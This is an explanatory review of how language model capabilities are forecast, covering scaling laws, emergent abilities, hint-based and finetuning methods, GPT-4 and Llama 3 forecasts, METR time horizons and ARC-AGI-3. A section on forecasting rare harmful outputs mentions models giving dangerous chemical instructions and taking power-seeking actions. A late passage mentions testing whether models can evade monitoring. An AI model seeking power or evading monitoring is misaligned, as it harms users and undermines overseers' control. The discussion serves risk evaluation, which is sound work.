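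The direct formula has the same form as the one Schaeffer's group derived for all-or-nothing answers, where it follows from a power law in the loss on each token. No such derivation exists for multiple-choice tests, and Krajewski and colleagues offer no mechanism. For now the formula is an empirical curve with two constants per test, both of which depend on the training data. When Krajewski's group trained models only on general web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

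*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a neural network that forecasts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tests, the network's average error was 2.0 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for S-curves fitted to the loss. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data, but it does not explain why a score rises.

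### Learning from models other people trained

Training a ladder of models is expensive, and a single family seldom has more than a few sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used 77 public models from 21 families. Compute alone predicts ability poorly across families, because some developers get much more ability from the same compute. They therefore looked for a better measure in the models' scores on eight common tests.

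They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97 per cent of those differences. Within each model family, the main combination rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-curve to predict the score on a new task from these combinations, and expressed each model's ability as the compute that one of Meta's Llama 2 models would need to match it.

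They fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The table gives the typical error in points, calculated from the published squared errors.

| Task | S-curve in compute | S-curve in measured ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
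| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

With so many models, the apparent jumps became smooth curves, though some were steep. On the published curve for subtraction, the score rises from 10 to 90 per cent with a 6-fold increase in equivalent compute, while the same rise on the questions in Persian takes a 78-fold increase. At the steepest point of each curve, a 25 per cent error in a model's equivalent compute changes the forecast by 13 percentage points for subtraction and 6 for Persian.

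Ruan and colleagues registered their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, with good results. Because they registered the formulas first, they could not have adjusted the curves to fit the new scores. But the method needs a model's scores on other tests, so it cannot by itself predict how an untrained model will perform. It describes models with a few variables, as physicists try to do with large systems, but it derives those variables from correlations between test scores rather than from a theory of how networks learn.

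### Finding a trend before the score rises

Abilities that no existing model has shown are the hardest to predict. Researchers have tried to find a usable trend by sampling more answers, training models further on the task, and giving the models hints.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had each model attempt a problem until it succeeded r times, usually once or twice. They estimated its chance of success as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, they could detect success rates of about 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They fitted the same kind of curve as Krajewski's group, but with model size in place of compute. Using smaller models, starting at 30 million parameters, they predicted the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with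 a deviation of 0.05 per cent.

Such close agreement must be partly luck, because each estimate is rough. For a rare success, r/K with r = 2 averages about twice the true probability, although this matters less when the same bias affects every model. On some tasks the improvement sped up with model size, and the formula did not fit. The method also does not suit multiple-choice tests, where a model can soon succeed by guessing.

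Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained weak models further on examples of the task (finetuning). This made the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples moved the onset further. The group described the score by

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0),

where L is the loss on general text before finetuning and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. They fitted how E depends on the number of examples, then extrapolated down to the handful that a prompt normally contains. The corner at L = E resembles the onset of magnetization, but they chose this formula because it marks a definite starting point.

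On four tests where larger models already had the ability, the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value. An error of that size can still mean a large difference in compute, since by the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5.5 times as much. But many of the errors were much smaller, and in some cases the group predicted the onset from models with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

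Van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier instead of changing the model. They showed each model part of a worked solution, or hid some of its words, or combined the model's predictions with those of a stronger model. Even weak models then solved some problems, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, H. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, one S-curve described all the results:

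score = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₁·log C + b₂·H + b₃))).

A hint therefore has the same effect as extra compute. The forecaster fits the curve to small models with hints and reads off the score of a large model at H = 0. The group used Delphi models with at most 10^20 operations to predict the GSM8K score of the model with 1,000 times as much compute, and came within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

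Hints are useful for forecasting only if they help stronger models more than weaker ones. If a test gave away the answers to a random half of its questions, every model that had scored zero would score 50 per cent, and the forecaster still could not tell them apart. Writing hints also requires that someone has already solved the problems, which may not be possible for abilities beyond those of people and current models. Using one training run at each size, instead of three at most sizes, raised the average error in the Delphi forecasts from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

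Changing H shifts the curve along the log C axis without making it steeper. A physicist would recognise this collapse without sharpening, which also appears in Schaeffer's formula for answers of different lengths. But van Adrichem and colleagues found the pattern by plotting scores and fitted its constants by ordinary regression.

### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

The same reasoning can help developers estimate risks. A model may behave well in a test with a few thousand prompts but produce something dangerous once users have sent it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to forecast this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, rather than recording only whether one occurred, then studied how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

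Suppose the worst of 100 test prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. Trying each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not produce the output. But −log p for the worst prompt has fallen by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. If every tenfold increase in prompts lowers it by another quarter, it will be 5.8 for the worst of a million prompts, which is a probability of 0.3 per cent.

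In this example, −log p falls as a power law in the number of prompts n, with an exponent of 0.125. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns, so a forecaster can fit the pattern to the most dangerous test prompts and extrapolate from it. Physicists would call this insensitivity to detail universality, but it involves no phase transition or model of the network.

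Jones's group found that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test. The behaviours tested included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. People who deliberately search for harmful outputs, or who share prompts that produce them, would make the worst cases more common than the forecast implies.

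## How forecasts of leading models turned out

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known scaling-law forecasts that a developer made before seeing the results. OpenAI published the forecasts and outcomes together in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so outsiders have to trust its account of which came first.

### GPT-4

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with an irreducible loss term to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss lies on the fitted curve in the published graph, though OpenAI gives no figure for the error.

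The forecast was easier than the ten-thousandfold gap suggests, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, multiplying compute by 10,000 still leaves about a fifth of the reducible loss. If a forecaster overestimated the exponent by 5 per cent, the predicted loss for a model like Chinchilla would be only about 0.01 too low. Keeping the training method working equally well at every size was probably harder, since a run as large as GPT-4's allows little repeated tuning. The accurate forecast is evidence that OpenAI's engineers managed this.

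OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It assumed that

−(average of log pass rate) = a·C^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a given problem, C is the compute, and a and k are fitted constants. Hu's and Krajewski's groups later used formulas of the same kind. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how smaller models had done on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published graph. It was almost as good for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

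The logarithm of zero is infinite, so OpenAI could use only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore concerned abilities that small models already had in a weak form. An average of logarithms also differs from a test score. If a model solves one problem in 90 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent, its average pass rate is 45.5 per cent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5 per cent. The technical report contains no forecast of GPT-4's score on HumanEval as a whole, which was 67 per cent.

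OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remained hard to predict. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $20 is a bad one, even if the person happens to win. But in the worked examples given first, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so the model can learn the wrong rule of judging bets by their outcome. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models start near chance on this task and fall below it at about 10^22 training operations. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

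### Llama 3

Meta described a similar exercise in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and fitted how the best model size grows with compute. The fit put the optimum for the planned budget of 3.8×10^25 operations at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

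The researchers also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They first predicted the loss on the right answers from compute, then predicted the score from that loss. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the final model used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. But for the second step they added Meta's older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small models and already scored well above chance. They therefore knew much of the S-curve relating loss to score beforehand, which would not have been possible for a test on which every existing model failed.

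### New recipes and algorithmic progress

OpenAI and Meta each forecast the performance of a model that they trained in the same way as the small models used for the forecast. A fitted law holds for one combination of architecture, dataset and training method, and developers change all three from one generation of models to the next.

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that these algorithmic changes have contributed more to the growth in capabilities in recent years than the growth in compute has. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of their compute have usually been too high. An outsider using a scaling law would therefore have used the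 wrong compute figure as well as the wrong training recipe. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate of this progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining many benchmarks into one scale of ability, which let them compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. They found that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a year later a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to reach the same ability. If the same gain applied to the loss, the refitted Chinchilla exponents imply that a year of better methods would reduce the reducible loss by 27 per cent with no extra compute, a reduction that a forecaster using the previous year's constants would miss.

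Other estimates are much lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient over six years, or less than twice as efficient each year.

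The scale of the experiments may explain part of the gap, because some improvements help larger models more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of transformers replacing LSTMs, an older type of network for text. A transformer trained with 10^15 operations did as well as an LSTM with about 6 times as much compute, and at 10^17 operations the advantage was about 28-fold. If both losses follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, the transformer's exponent must be at least a third larger. The better designs that Hestness and colleagues compared did not change the exponent, but forecasters cannot assume the same of every new architecture.

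### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published four years of loss data for its own models. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track loss and use it in shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on unseen program code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

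The exact factor is uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's range of four to ten, and adds that measures of ability did not speed up as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text.

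The bend may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. On this account, the loss fell faster because OpenAI adopted a better training recipe and used more computing power in the same few months, not because a scaling law broke. A law fitted to its earlier models could not have predicted when those changes would come.

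### Reinforcement learning

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict text, and neural scaling laws describe the loss at this stage. In reinforcement learning, they attempt tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The second stage can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

Kaplan illustrated this with figures for OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. In these figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a pretraining loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of ability that Anthropic compiles from many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. The comparison is rough because, as Radar Digital notes, the tests behind the index were run with different settings for different models. Still, the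 difference in score between GPT-4o and o3 is more than twice that between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Du and colleagues found a close match between loss and scores in models that had only been pretrained. Kaplan points out that once developers add large amounts of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss gives a rough minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. The two-step forecasts that worked for Llama 3 then need a third step to account for this training.

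Khatri, Madaan and colleagues provided a candidate in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They described the share of problems solved, R, by a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the share before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. For example, a model that starts at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent, B = 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 processor-hours, reaches 40 per cent at the midpoint, 50 per cent after 30,000 hours and 56 per cent after 90,000.

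The share of problems solved cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must eventually level off. Far beyond the midpoint of the curve, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law in compute, C^(−B). In practice, this differs from pretraining because the ceiling depends on the recipe. Khatri's group found that some design choices raised the ceiling, while others only changed how fast the model approached it. Some methods that looked better in short runs had a lower ceiling.

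The group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of one run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. This forecast covered only a doubling of compute, compared with a factor of 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. It also needed data from well into the run, because far below the midpoint the formula reduces to a gain of (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B. Early data therefore cannot distinguish a high ceiling with a distant midpoint from a low ceiling with a near one.

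### Forecasts from the calendar

A forecaster can also extend a trend over time, without using compute or loss. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people.

METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months, and later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. The first three rows below come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. Growth in the first three rows is calculated from the doubling time, and the doubling time in the last row is calculated from the growth.

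| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Rate given in early 2026 | 110 days | 10-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time soon produce large differences in the forecast. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, a doubling time of seven months implies a sevenfold increase, and one of four months a 32-fold increase. Extrapolating the original trend correctly predicted exponential growth, but would have underestimated the horizon if the faster rate held throughout.

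Part of the change came from the measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the current version uses the same method as the first but a larger set of tasks. The forum post reports that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which raised its estimate of the rate of progress. Even the larger set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, METR (2026) wrote, and a horizon is hard to measure when a model succeeds at almost every task.

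Forecasts based on arguments about the causes of progress have not clearly been more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Greenblatt thought it plausible that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. The horizon fell short of that, and progress was only somewhat faster than before. The forum post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' compute and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's update of November 2026 showed no general slowdown, though the prediction also covers 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential progress on some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. For example, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered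 none of the tests useful.

Calendar trends can also forecast individual benchmarks, without a theory of learning. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on past data. They chose one that predicts a model's rating in blind comparisons by users from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. In February 2025 they forecast that the best systems would solve 87 per cent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about 6 points too high.

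These trends also change slope, usually for reasons that become clear only later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI dates the change in its own index of ability to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast.

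The industry-wide trend may combine several separate changes. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a forecaster would have had to predict when each company would adopt the method, and neither a calendar trend nor a scaling law gives those dates.

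### The case of ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of the puzzles, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard set-up and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

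The March scores alone could not have supported a forecast of this rise, because they all lay on the flat part of the curve. Methods that look for weak signs of an ability, such as giving the model hints or a very large number of attempts, might have found a trend in scores below 1 per cent, but a forecast would still have had to account for the next models' training as well as their size. The 30-point difference between the two set-ups came from the software around the model, which no formula for loss includes.

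A simple base rate would have been a better guide. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. Someone who applied this to ARC-AGI-3 in March would have expected models to master it fairly soon, without knowing anything about how networks learn. But a range from months to years is too wide to predict November 2026 specifically, and because the base rate applies to nearly every benchmark, it doesn't explain why this one should saturate sooner than another.

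### Planning a training run and foreseeing its results

Scaling laws have been most useful to the people who train models. Meta used one to choose the size of Llama 3 before committing its full budget. OpenAI used one to check that GPT-4's training was working, since a loss well above the curve would have pointed to a fault. Paying for a large run is also much less risky when a developer can predict its loss from tests that use a ten-thousandth of the compute. This probably encouraged investment in larger models, although a lower loss alone does not show that a model will be worth its cost.

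The laws were much less useful for predicting which abilities would arrive, or when. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's scale. According to the summary of Pachocki's figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki matched these abilities to losses after OpenAI had observed them.

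This makes loss less useful for regulating progress. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports publishing the data but objects to relying on loss, because a cap on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A cap could also push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Kaplan would instead combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

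Pachocki also expects future models to show further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. This forecast would be hard to prove wrong because it does not name the capabilities. The date is also uncertain, since a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate since February 2026, but almost three years at the rate before that.
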